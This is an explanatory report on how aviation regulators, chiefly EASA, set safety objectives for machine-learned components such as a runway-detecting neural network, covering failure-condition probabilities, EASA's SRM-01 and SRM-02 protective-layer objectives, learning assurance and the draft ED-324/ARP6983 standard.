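# Top-level objectives for reducing the safety risk of machine-learned components

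## Learned components and the chain from hazard to requirement

A learned component is a part of a technical system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. Engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the component until its outputs match them closely enough. Manufacturers have begun to put such components, most of them neural networks, into aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure or kill. Before an authority can approve one, somebody has to state what it must achieve for safety. This statement is the top-level objective, and all of the developer's later tests and arguments must trace back to it.

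Aviation has unusually explicit procedures for this. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the EU regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), includes a group of top-level objectives under the heading "AI safety risk mitigation". These objectives are hard to follow without knowing how aircraft engineers ordinarily get from a hazard to a testable requirement, using a method developed around hydraulics, wiring and hand-written code.

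In one type of visual landing aid, a camera in the aircraft's nose films the view ahead during the approach. A neural network locates the runway's four corners in each image. Ordinary software then uses those four points and the runway's known dimensions to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the touchdown point, and a display or an autopilot uses that position to guide the landing. EASA includes a system of this type, studied with the company Daedalean, among its use cases. Only the network is learned. The camera, the geometry software, the display and the pilot belong to the surrounding system, and much of the later disagreement is about how far they can be relied on for safety.

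### From hazard to requirement

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as an aircraft descending towards the grass beside the runway while its display shows it on course. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines severity with likelihood. Aircraft engineers mostly work with a narrower term, the failure condition. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as a condition that affects the aeroplane, its occupants or other people and is caused or partly caused by failures or errors, taking into account the phase of flight, the surroundings and outside events.

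The chain starts with a functional hazard assessment. Early in the design, engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft and its systems stopped or worked incorrectly, largely leaving aside how the function will be implemented. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, which amends the certification specifications for large aeroplanes, extends the assessment to failure conditions that come from "normal responses to unusual or abnormal external factors". For example, low sun on a wet taxiway might lead the runway network to mark the taxiway as the runway, even though nothing in the system is broken.

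For the landing aid, the assessment would find at least two failure conditions. The guidance may disappear, in which case the pilot breaks off the approach and tries again. Or it may be wrong without warning, which in low cloud could cause the aircraft to hit the ground. The same error is much less serious on a clear day when the pilot is watching the runway. So the severity depends on how people use the aid as well as on how well the network performs.

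Next, each failure condition receives a safety objective. The worse the effect, the lower the probability the designer may allow. EASA sets out the scale in AMC 25.1309, its acceptable means of compliance for aircraft systems and equipment, and the FAA uses the same figures for these three classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
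| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Minor failure conditions, such as a slight increase in workload, may be probable, and conditions with no effect on safety have no limit.

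The figure of 10⁻⁹ came from a rough calculation, which EASA recounts. Historical records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Nobody can check this total until every system on the aircraft has its own numerical analysis, so the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

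The figures are averages over a fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a given hazardous condition would occur about nine times on average. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number is 0.09, which fits the definition of "extremely improbable" as an event not anticipated in the entire life of the type. The FAA treats the numbers as aids to engineering judgement, and a calculation that meets them is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough.

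Once the objectives are set, the designer chooses an architecture. Engineers must assume that any single element can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and no single failure may be catastrophic. For the landing aid, this suggests adding a second, independent source of position, adding a check that withdraws the guidance when something looks wrong, or restricting use to weather in which the pilot can see the runway. The probability objectives also cover warnings. Where a failure would be catastrophic if nobody learned of it, EASA requires the combination of the failure and the missing warning to be extremely improbable.

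Pilots are treated differently. Neither regulator currently considers it feasible to quantify crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the required action does not overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the crew makes the correction. This assumption seems generous for a landing aid a few seconds before touchdown, and the FAA tells applicants to consider cases in which the crew may not respond in time.

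The designer then allocates safety requirements to the parts. Each requirement must be precise enough to check, for instance that the guidance must disappear within a stated time when two position sources disagree by more than a stated distance. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) distinguishes validation, which establishes that the requirements are correct and complete, from verification, which establishes that the finished part meets them.

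### Why software has an assurance level and no failure rate

A relay or a valve fails because something in it wears, cracks or burns out, and records from many copies give a failure rate. A programming mistake is present from the day of delivery in every aircraft in the fleet, and it gives the same wrong result whenever the triggering inputs occur. Those inputs occur at some rate, but nobody can estimate it because nobody knows which inputs they are (if anyone did, they would fix the mistake). Aviation therefore distinguishes errors from failures. In the definition that EASA adopts, errors "may cause Failures, but are not considered to be Failures".

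Engineers can find the errors in a simple system by testing everything. The FAA explains that exhaustive testing of a complex system is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. In 2003, European airworthiness rules therefore introduced development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

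The amount of work required depends on the severity of the failure condition the software could contribute to. Level A corresponds to catastrophic conditions, B to hazardous, C to major and D to minor, although EASA lets developers take credit for architectural independence when they assign levels. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the applicant should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce the evidence. The levels differ in substance; at level D, for example, the source code is not part of the approved type design.

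None of these levels corresponds to a failure rate per flight hour. Level A represents confidence in the development work, and the belief that such work produces software fit for a 10⁻⁹ function rests on engineering judgement and experience. EASA once proposed wording for AMC 25.1309 that would have made this confidence a safety objective in itself. Some of the 16 parties who commented found this controversial, and EASA withdrew the text. The guidance therefore continued to treat development assurance as a way to comply with an objective.

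### What changes when the component is learned

In EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), machine learning covers algorithms whose performance improves with exposure to data. The runway network is a function f(x; w) of an image x and a long list of numbers w, its weights. The developers gather N images xᵢ in which the true corner positions yᵢ are known. Training then changes the weights in many small steps so as to lower the average error

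(1/N) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where the loss measures how far the network's corners lie from the true ones. When the average is low enough, the developers freeze the weights and install the result. Both regulators are starting with components of this frozen type. A frozen network is as repeatable as any other program, and the same image gives the same corners every time.

The existing standards still fit learned components badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for companies that build aircraft or avionics (Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace), so they have little motive to exaggerate the obstacles. Most of their points also follow directly from how a neural network computes.

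A developer can require a network to locate a runway's corners to within a given number of pixels. In conventional software, developers would then write more detailed requirements until a programmer could write code from them. For a learned network, no document specifies how a runway edge differs from a taxiway edge, and the training images take the place of detailed requirements. A gap in the images then acts like a missing requirement, except that no reviewer can find it by reading.

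Using a learned component also means losing traceability. A reviewer of ordinary code can trace a requirement to the lines that implement it, and any line back to the requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement is a warning sign. A single weight in a deep network has no meaning that a person could match to a requirement, so the reviewer cannot trace in either direction.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, different inputs take different branches, so a branch that no test reaches points to a missing test or to code that no requirement calls for. But a neural network carries out essentially the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Coverage is still somewhat useful for testing the program that runs the network, but it provides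 almost no evidence about whether the weights are right.

Finally, the error rate depends on the mix of inputs. Let P(c) be the share of landings that take place in condition c, and e(c) the network's error rate in that condition. The overall rate is

p = Σ P(c) · e(c).

An error rate for a learned component means little unless the conditions behind it are stated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gets 1 image in 10,000 wrong in clear daylight and 1 in 100 wrong at dusk on a wet runway. If dusk and rain coincide in 1% of landings, the overall error rate is about 2 in 10,000. An airline that flies northern routes in winter might meet those conditions in 30% of landings, and the same network would then have an error rate of about 31 in 10,000, roughly fifteen times higher.

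Hand-written software also fails only on certain inputs, so the contrast is one of degree. But developers are expected to remove any mistake they find in ordinary code, whereas a network normally keeps some errors even after successful training. Its faults are built in, like those of software, but appear in tests at a rate, like those of hardware. It therefore doesn't fit clearly into the old division between parts with a failure rate and parts with an assurance level.

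### Declared conditions and two kinds of uncertainty

The declared set of conditions in which the learned component has to work is called the operational design domain (ODD). For the runway network, it might cover paved runways of certain widths, distances from 3 kilometres down to the threshold, a range of approach angles, daylight, and visibility above some minimum. Conventional engineering has similar descriptions. For example, EASA already expects the flight manual to describe the operational domain of a system that warns of runway overruns, including all the conditions in which it should perform its function. With a learned component, developers also use the ODD to decide which data to collect for training and testing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, when Collins Aerospace sought FAA review of a small level D neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, its first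 submission described the ODD alongside the training data and the test results.

An operational design domain (ODD) lists conditions in words and numerical ranges, but the network receives pixels. A runway with fresh black repairs across its markings may therefore meet every condition in the ODD and still look unlike anything in the training set.

This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The developers have too few examples of some situation, or none, so the data do not determine what the network will do there. More data of the right type reduces this uncertainty. The other kind, aleatory uncertainty, is randomness in the data themselves. In thick haze, the image may not contain enough information to place the far corners exactly, and two people marking the same picture would put them in different places. More hazy pictures would not help, but a better camera or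 a tighter ODD might.

The distinction matters for any measure that relies on the network's confidence score. The score can be a fair guide to errors caused by haze, because training includes many hazy images on which the network errs, but it is a poor guide to errors on unfamiliar scenes. Networks can return high confidence for images unlike any they were trained on.

### Four ways to set the goal

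Somebody still has to write the requirement for the runway network. A developer can judge the residual risk, the risk that remains after the planned safety measures, and add protection outside the network where confidence in the network is too low. An authority can instead require a controlled process for the data, the training and the trained model, which EASA calls learning assurance. It can also set a risk target, a stated limit on how often a given harm or failure may occur, and let the developer decide how to meet it. Or the developer can present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

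## EASA's two objectives: judge the residual risk, then add protection

EASA's guidance of March 2024 turns judging the residual risk and adding protection into two objectives. Under SRM-01 (SRM stands for safety risk mitigation), the applicant (the company seeking approval) decides whether its work on the learned component is good enough or whether the system needs an extra layer of protection. Under SRM-02, the applicant provides that layer. The objectives and their explanation take up two of the guidance's 283 pages, so their interpretation depends heavily on individual words, especially "acceptable".

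### The four building blocks

EASA sorts its expectations for AI into four "building blocks". One recurring term is explainability, the ability to give people understandable and relevant information about how a system arrives at its results.

| Building block | What it covers | Can a protective layer make up for gaps in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | Description of the application; safety, security and ethics assessments | No |
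| AI assurance | Learning assurance; explanations for engineers, auditors and accident investigators | Yes |
| Human factors for AI | Explanations for pilots and controllers; teamwork between people and AI; handling of errors | Unclear for the explanations, otherwise no |
| AI safety risk mitigation | The protective layer itself | Does not apply |

Every applicant must complete the full trustworthiness analysis. The depth of the other three blocks depends on how critical the application is and how much authority the AI has.

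The "unclear" in the table results from EASA's reorganisation of its building blocks. Explainability was a separate block in 2021. EASA later moved explanations for engineers into AI assurance and explanations for pilots into human factors, but SRM-01 still refers to "the explainability building block". If engineers understand the runway network well but pilots get a confusing display, it is therefore unclear whether a protective layer may compensate for the display. The cautious reading is that it may not, since a monitor does little for a pilot who cannot interpret the screen.

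### Why EASA wants a protective layer at all

EASA's main reason is that nobody may be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. In its first *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, EASA (2020) explained that a frozen network's output for a new input depends on how that input relates to the training data. Engineers may therefore be unable to predict the output or explain it afterwards. The roadmap gives the example of a network that distinguished wolves from dogs fairly accurately by detecting snow in the background. A runway network could similarly rely on the mown grass beside the tarmac, pass its tests, and then fail when an aircraft approached a runway in a desert.

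EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (2021) included "quantifiable generalisation guarantees" among its objectives, meaning a demonstrated limit on how much worse a network may perform on data it has not seen. By 2024 EASA acknowledged that it had no means of compliance to offer for several demanding objectives at the highest levels of criticality. It also launched a research project to look for some. An applicant may therefore do everything that current methods allow and still fall short, and EASA treats this shortfall as a residual risk that other measures may be able to mitigate.

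The other reason is that a new network has no service experience. Engineers trust many conventional designs partly because similar ones have flown for decades, but a network cannot build such a record until it flies. EASA therefore wants precautions to protect occupants, third parties and critical infrastructure in the meantime.

These two reasons are not fully consistent. In the same two pages, EASA writes that the layer is "solely" to address partial coverage of the explainability and learning assurance objectives. On a strict reading, an applicant who covered all of those objectives would need no layer, even for a network that had never flown, although the network's novelty would still be a reason to add one. In practice, the authority could probably insist on a layer, because SRM-01 requires the applicant to consider service experience.

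### SRM-01: deciding whether protection is needed

The applicant makes this decision after defining the activities for all the other building blocks. "Defining" appears to mean planning them, so the test results may still be months away. Deciding this early makes sense for an aircraft, because adding a second position source to a finished design is expensive. But the results can show that the judgement was wrong, and the objective includes no explicit step for repeating it.

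EASA lists five considerations, including the coverage of explainability and the coverage of learning assurance. For the runway network, the applicant would mark which of the applicable objectives it can meet in full. It might have good records of where its images came from and a thorough set of tests, but no convincing generalisation guarantee and only a rough idea of which parts of an image the network uses. A protective layer would have to cover those gaps.

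The third is service experience, "if any". EASA separately expects organisations to collect operational data and assess safety continuously once a system is in use, so experience should accumulate. EASA does not state how many flight hours would count, or whether hours on one type of aircraft count for another.

The fourth consideration is the AI level, EASA's measure of how much authority people hand over to the system. At Level 1 the system assists a person, who makes every decision. At Level 2 it makes some decisions and takes some actions itself under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. A landing aid that only shows the pilot a position would probably be Level 1. If it steered the aircraft through the autopilot while the pilot supervised, it would be Level 2. A system at a higher level is more likely to need protection.

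The fifth is criticality, or how bad the consequences are if the learned part goes wrong. EASA stresses that this is largely independent of the AI level. A display that only assists the pilot can still be safety-critical, as the landing aid is in low cloud, when the pilot has little else to go by.

EASA does not weight these considerations or say how to combine them. It adds that applicants should revisit any qualitative analysis, presumably because a judgement that "the data are representative" can hide more problems than a measurement would. The protection should also be "commensurate with the residual risk/unknown".

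SRM-01 requires the applicant to decide whether it understands the network well enough, and the authority can challenge that decision. The applicant may conclude that no extra protection is needed, and two competent applicants with the same network could reach different conclusions while both complying with the text.

### SRM-02: providing the protection

When the answer is that the system needs protection, the applicant has to establish it. EASA offers two examples of how.

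One is a monitor with a conventional backup. A function outside the network checks its output during flight. If the output looks wrong, the function makes the AI-based system passive, so that its output no longer has any effect, and a traditional system takes over. In the landing aid, the monitor could blank the camera guidance when it disagreed too much with radio navigation, and leave the pilot with the conventional instruments. (How well such monitors work is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

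The monitor in SRM-02 also takes the AI out of use, which goes beyond the monitoring that applicants should provide anyway. In the 2021 guidance, EASA already expected them to check that inputs stay within the declared operating conditions and outputs within the specified performance, but the only response it required to a deviation was to tell the user.

The other example is an off switch for the user. EASA says its purpose is to keep the user from "being distracted by erroneous outputs", which assumes that the user knows they are erroneous. A pilot who sees the landing aid marking a lake as a runway can turn it off, but a pilot in cloud has no reason to if the guidance looks steady and is 40 metres to the left. Elsewhere in the same document, EASA warns that people will come to rely on AI systems as these become more reliable, without fully understanding their limits. An off switch therefore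 becomes less useful against a network's rare errors as the network improves.

Users also need a fallback when a function is switched off. If a voice interface degrades, EASA considers it "neither sufficient nor acceptable" simply to mute it, and the user must have another way to interact with the system. SRM-02 does not require a fallback for its off switch, though one seems just as necessary for a landing aid in poor visibility.

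Whatever the layer consists of, the applicant should evaluate it in the safety assessment and, if necessary, define and verify safety requirements for it. These may include independence from the learned component. In the landing aid, for example, low sun could blind the monitor and the network at once if they used the same camera. EASA says only that requirements "may include" independence at an "appropriate" level, so the applicant and the authority have to work out how much independence is enough.

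EASA says this added protection is meant to minimise the probability that the AI/ML constituent (the bounded part of the system containing the learned component) produces unintended or unexplainable outputs. Neither the monitor nor the off switch reduces that probability. The network still misplaces the corners as often as before, and the added layer only stops some of those errors from reaching the pilot. EASA probably means the outputs of the whole system. An applicant who took the wording literally would try to improve the network, which is the job of learning assurance.

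SRM-02 therefore ensures that a layer exists where the applicant has found one necessary and that the layer goes through the safety assessment, but not that it catches any particular share of the errors. EASA says the monitor and the switch "may be used to gain confidence".

### No figure for "acceptable"

Under SRM-01, the applicant has to reduce residual risks "to an acceptable level". Neither objective includes a number, a scale or a method for finding one.

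For large aeroplanes, an applicant can take probability objectives from the existing system safety requirements. EASA took the view in 2021 that these requirements remain valid for AI-based systems, provided that new means of compliance fill the gaps. Wrong guidance without warning would then have to meet the probability objective for its severity class, whether a neural network or a faulty wire caused it.

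That covers only part of SRM-01, because "residual risk/unknown" combines risk that can be measured with gaps in knowledge. Suppose tests show that the runway network misplaces a corner in 2 images out of 10,000. The applicant can use this rate in the safety assessment and compare the result with the permitted probability. Suppose also that nobody knows how the network responds to runways with fresh black repairs. The table of probabilities sets no limit for this epistemic uncertainty, so the authority has to decide case by case how much is tolerable, at least until it has handled enough applications to establish a practice.

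In air traffic management, some providers, such as those supplying data or communications, carry out a "safety support assessment" instead of a safety assessment. They assess whether their service performs as specified, while others assess the harm that may follow. These providers therefore have to express "acceptable" in terms of service performance.

### Does this license weak assurance?

An applicant could do a poor job on the data and training, add a monitor and call the remaining risk acceptable. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a position that would rule this out. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation. In its view, labelling a system "AI" does not make a lower level of control or understanding possible or necessary.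 The argument doesn't depend on pilots' obvious interest in keeping decisions with pilots.

EASA does not allow a protective layer to make up for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments (see the right-hand column of the table above). The applicant must still identify the failure conditions, classify their severity and trace what happens when the network is wrong. The safety assessment also covers the layer itself, so the applicant cannot just assert that it works.

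This limit has more force than it first appears to. The safety assessment needs information about the network, and much of it comes from learning assurance. Let e be the rate of dangerous network errors per flight hour, and m the share of them that the layer misses. Dangerous guidance then reaches the pilot at the rate

r = e · m.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the permitted rate is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the applicant has solid evidence that e is no more than 10⁻³, the layer may miss 1 error in 100. If the evidence is poor, a cautious assessor might assume 10⁻¹, and the layer may miss only 1 in 10,000. An applicant with weak learning assurance therefore needs a much better layer and has to prove that it is that good.

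However, the calculation protects against weak assurance only if someone insists on doing it. EASA accepts qualitative analysis in several places, so an applicant could call the network's errors "rare" and the monitor "effective" without giving a number for either. SRM-01 also sets no minimum share of the learning assurance objectives that the applicant must meet before the layer may cover the rest. The clearest limit is EASA's decision, separate from these two objectives, to accept no learned components at the highest assurance levels for now.

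EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning, with tighter wording, to AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. Its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities proposes that a tool may need no qualification if somebody "fully and independently" verifies its outputs. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. SRM-02 has no equivalent of "fully", which is understandable because a monitor has a fraction of a second to judge an image, while an engineer can spend a week checking a tool's results. The protective layer is therefore only a partial substitute for assurance, and SRM-02 does not specify how much assurance it can replace.

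The objection seems half right. EASA's text stops an applicant from skipping the hazard analysis, but it leaves the quality of the network largely to the authority's judgement. The pilots' alternative is clearer but would probably exclude deep neural networks from safety-critical functions for many years, because their inner workings are hard to understand in the way the association demands. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much safety such systems would add, which EASA's two objectives do not require the applicant to estimate.

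### From a list of ideas to proposed rules

EASA's 2020 roadmap contained no objectives on this subject. It listed five ways of supervising an AI application that nobody fully understands: keep a human in command or in the loop; monitor the output and fall back on a traditional system; enclose the learned component in hand-written rules; monitor it with an independent AI agent; or, in the longer term, "license" the AI, presumably much as authorities license pilots. EASA did not state what these measures could or could not compensate for.

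The 2021 guidance turned the idea into SRM-01 and SRM-02. EASA kept the monitor and the licensing idea, added the off switch, and prohibited using such measures to make up for weak safety assessments. It dropped the human in the loop, the enclosing rules and the independent agent from the list, but the list is open-ended, so an applicant could still propose them. In its September 2026 paper, EASA is more explicit about people as a safeguard and notes that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough.

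The wording of the two objectives hardly changed between 2021 and 2024 (for example, "cybersecurity" became "information security"), but they now apply to more systems. The 2021 guidance was for Level 1 systems, which assist, while the 2024 guidance also covers Level 2 systems, which act. The listed examples have not been expanded accordingly. An off switch is a reasonable precaution for a display that gives advice, but a more doubtful one for a system that is flying the approach when the pilot turns it off.

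None of these documents is law. In both versions of the guidance, EASA states that the objectives are not "definitive or detailed guidance" and do not guarantee approval. However, EASA may refer to them in a certification review item, which records how a project will handle a specific issue. According to EASA, certification projects were already applying the guidance by May 2023 through special conditions, which are requirements the agency adds when existing rules do not cover a design. A company could therefore have to meet SRM-01 to gain approval before any general rule requires it.

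EASA is preparing general rules, partly because of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the law under which EASA works. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, in Chapter III, Section 2, reach aviation through EASA's rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking, gives the 2024 guidance as the basis. The list of laws to amend includes fourteen existing regulations and three broader regulatory frameworks, covering areas from airworthiness and pilot licensing to ground handling.

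The first formal result was Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the Act. The public had three months to comment, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA told Halldale that the second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA also named safety risk mitigation among the elements the framework addresses. This and the choice of the 2024 guidance as the basis make it likely that the substance of SRM-01 and SRM-02 will carry over into the rules in some form.

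Proposed Issue 03 of the guidance followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. An off switch cannot reduce the risk if nobody is there to press it.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, suggests how EASA intends to deal with this. It describes two new forms of oversight. Under "remote oversight", a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under "delegated oversight", an independent "operational oversight system" emulates the watchful human. The essay links both to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. It describes safety risk mitigation as managing the dangers of advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight. EASA's announcement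 confirms the remote and absent users but mentions neither delegated oversight nor a new role for safety risk mitigation, so this report relies on the essay for those two points.

If the essay is accurate, the protective layer is gaining a second purpose. In the 2024 guidance, it compensates for engineers' incomplete understanding of the network. At Level 3, it would also compensate for the absence of a human supervisor. Delegated oversight would resemble the independent agent from the 2020 list. It would raise a legal question as well as a technical one, because it is unclear whether a machine imitating a supervisor provides human oversight. EASA wrote in 2023 that Article 14 might need updating before the most autonomous products could be allowed.

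EASA still described both the 2025 rules and Issue 03 as proposals in its September 2026 conference paper. The paper summarises the trustworthiness framework in four themes (AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics) and leaves out safety risk mitigation, but an omission from a four-page overview for foreign authorities is weak evidence that the policy has changed. For now, the 2024 text of SRM-01 and SRM-02 remains the published version that applicants can plan around. It first requires them to describe how much of the learning assurance work they have been able to do.

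## Objectives for the development process

Under SRM-01, learning assurance may fall short and need backing up. For ordinary aviation software, however, authorities mostly examine the development work, and the engineers now writing an industry standard for learned components want to build on that practice. In this approach, the top-level objective is a controlled process in which the developer works with rigour that matches the harm the component could do, and may install it once the required work is complete.

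### The case for controlling the process

Duplicating a component gives almost no protection against a design error, because every copy contains the same error. If one copy of the runway network mistakes a wet taxiway for a runway, a second copy given the same image will make the same mistake at the same time. Developers therefore have to prevent design errors or find them before delivery.

Engineers can reduce the safety risk of a learned component more effectively if they know where errors enter its development. Someone may overlook a weather condition, label runway corners carelessly, let test images leak into the training set, or damage the network while converting it for the aircraft's computer. An engineer can look for each of these mistakes and correct it, but cannot tell from a measured error rate of 1 in 5,000 which of them occurred. EASA drew this conclusion in 2021 and proposed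 moving the assurance effort to the data and to "the learning and its verification" (Aviation Today, 2021).

EASA's definition of learning assurance requires developers to find and correct errors in the learning process, and the finished constituent to meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance". Developers must therefore correct a batch of mislabelled images, but the specified performance may allow for mistakes that a network still makes after an error-free learning process.

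### From requirements to the aircraft's computer

Engineers draw ordinary development as a V. The left arm runs down from the needs of the aircraft to the design of each part, and the right arm runs back up through the tests. For machine-learned components, EASA joins two Vs into a W. The developers go down to prepare the data and train the model, and up to verify the trained model. Then they go down again to convert it for the aircraft's hardware, and up to verify the version that will fly. EASA expects them to repeat parts of this many times. The applicant starts with a plan for the whole sequence (objective DA-01). The non-learned parts follow the usual V in parallel.

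The requirements for the runway network cover accuracy, safety, security, and the detection of images unlike its training data. Under DA-03, the developers also define the parameters of the ODD, some of which matter only for a camera, such as contrast or blur from vibration. Their ranges may be narrower than those of the whole landing aid, or occasionally wider. For example, training on images from 3.5 kilometres might improve the network's performance at 3 kilometres, where the landing aid's own range ends. Experts then review whether the parameters and ranges are correct and complete.

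Later decisions can create requirements that nobody set at the start. Suppose the data team discards images with raindrops on the lens because they disrupt training. The network now depends on a dry lens, and the people assessing the landing aid's safety need to know that. Under DA-08 and DA-09, the applicant has to pass such "derived requirements" to the safety assessment and document their effects.

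Preparing the data comes next, and EASA expects this step to take a large part of the effort. Developers write quality requirements, including where the images came from, how accurate the labels are, and whether the images still suit the period of use, because airports resurface and repaint their runways. Under DM-07, they must verify the data against these requirements throughout. Completeness is the hardest requirement. EASA suggests, as one method, dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the examples in each. Ten bands of distance, six of approach angle, six of sun height and five of visibility give 1,800 boxes, which would need 90,000 images at 50 per box. Adding eight types of runway surface raises this to 720,000 images.

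The boxes also cover only the parameters that somebody thought of, so the team will not see an empty box for a parameter it missed. Another method projects the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot and looks for clusters and gaps, but the plot can look full even when the data have holes. EASA reports that MLEAP, the EU-funded research project on approving machine learning, found no single adequate method. Assessors need several methods for each case, plus considerable expert work and judgement. The evidence that DM-07 has been met would therefore probably consist of counts, plots, label checks and a reasoned expert review, which another expert might dispute.

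DM-06 is easier to satisfy. The applicant must divide the data into a training set, a validation set for use during training, and a test set for verification. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the network, each with a true error rate of 1 in 100 images, and uses 1,000 test images to choose the best one. If the versions err independently, the chosen version will typically make about 5 errors on those images instead of 10, and the team would report about half the true error rate. The applicant can satisfy the objective with records showing which flights supplied each set and when the team used it. Separating individual images would not be enough, because two frames from the same approach are nearly identical.

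EASA places surprisingly light requirements on the training itself. Under LM-03, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the applicant must identify the training hardware and software, but must qualify them only if it wants certification credit for them. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to focus on the frozen model it produces.

LM-04 requires the applicant to quantify the generalisation guarantee for that model. For example, if the network misplaces a corner in 2 of 10,000 test images, the guarantee might be an upper bound of 5 in 10,000 on the rate for uncollected images from the same ODD, with 99% confidence. The expected evidence combines extensive tests on varied and difficult data with theoretical analysis, such as an analysis of the model's complexity. EASA makes complete and representative data a prerequisite, so any doubt left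 under DM-07 also applies to the bound. LM-04 therefore rests partly on the expert judgement that the data were good enough, although it looks like the most exact of these objectives.

Finally, the developers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, which has less memory and processing power than the machines used for training. They might round the weights to fewer digits, which could shift the corners slightly. Under LM-06, they must document such changes and show that they do not degrade the model's behaviour. Comparing the corners that both versions output for the same test images would be good evidence. If the manufacturer later changes the computer, it must analyse which objectives it has to meet again.

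### Scaling the work, and where EASA stops

The assurance level determines how much of this work the developer must do and how strictly. EASA's guidance has a chapter on fitting the objectives to the risk of each application, which uses the separation of data sets as an example. The training, validation and test sets must be strictly independent at high criticality, but at low criticality EASA could accept some shared data between the test set and the other two. This seems an odd place to save effort, because keeping the sets apart usually takes little work, while an overlap makes the test result too favourable by an amount that is hard to estimate.

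EASA will initially accept only constituents that have no items at the highest levels, A and B, however rigorous their development, and that are trained offline on labelled examples. The limit on levels would probably exclude the runway network from landings in low cloud, where wrong guidance could destroy the aircraft. The same network could qualify as a daytime aid for a pilot who can see the runway, if the hazard assessment supported level C or D.

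EASA also allows no reduction of level inside the constituent. In an ordinary system, developers can sometimes assign a lower level to a part because an independent part backs it up. But they cannot put two networks inside a level C constituent, have one check the other, and develop both to level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, being a small piece of a larger system does not qualify a network for a lower level either. It is less clear what happens when the backup is outside the constituent. A conventional navigation system built to level A might still justify assigning level C to the whole constituent, and the limit would then encourage designers to add protective layers.

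These limits are hard to reconcile with the process view. For ordinary software, regulators add objectives until they are willing to trust the result at level A. Nobody has yet persuaded EASA that any set of extra activities justifies the same trust in a neural network.

### An industry standard that keeps slipping

EASA's objectives define what an applicant should achieve, but developers also need agreed guidance on how to achieve it. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and its counterpart SAE International formed a joint committee for this purpose in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) presents the committee's initial analysis of the gaps in existing standards. The committee is now drafting a standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the aim is for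 authorities to recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

Committee members presented the seventh draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) to the FAA in August 2025. The draft covers aircraft with and without crew, as well as air traffic systems. It applies only to models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to level C. A developer whose hazard assessment gives a higher level cannot use it. Information security and human factors are outside its scope, though subgroups are working on both.

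The draft is organised around the constituent, which is one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them. Conventional system engineering and safety assessment apply down to its boundary. Inside, developers follow a separate life cycle of requirements, data management, model design, validation and verification. They then build the result under the existing software and hardware standards, which remain unchanged. Checking that the installed model still matches the trained one does not fit into those standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers cannot do this by verifying an individual software or hardware item and have to do it after integration.

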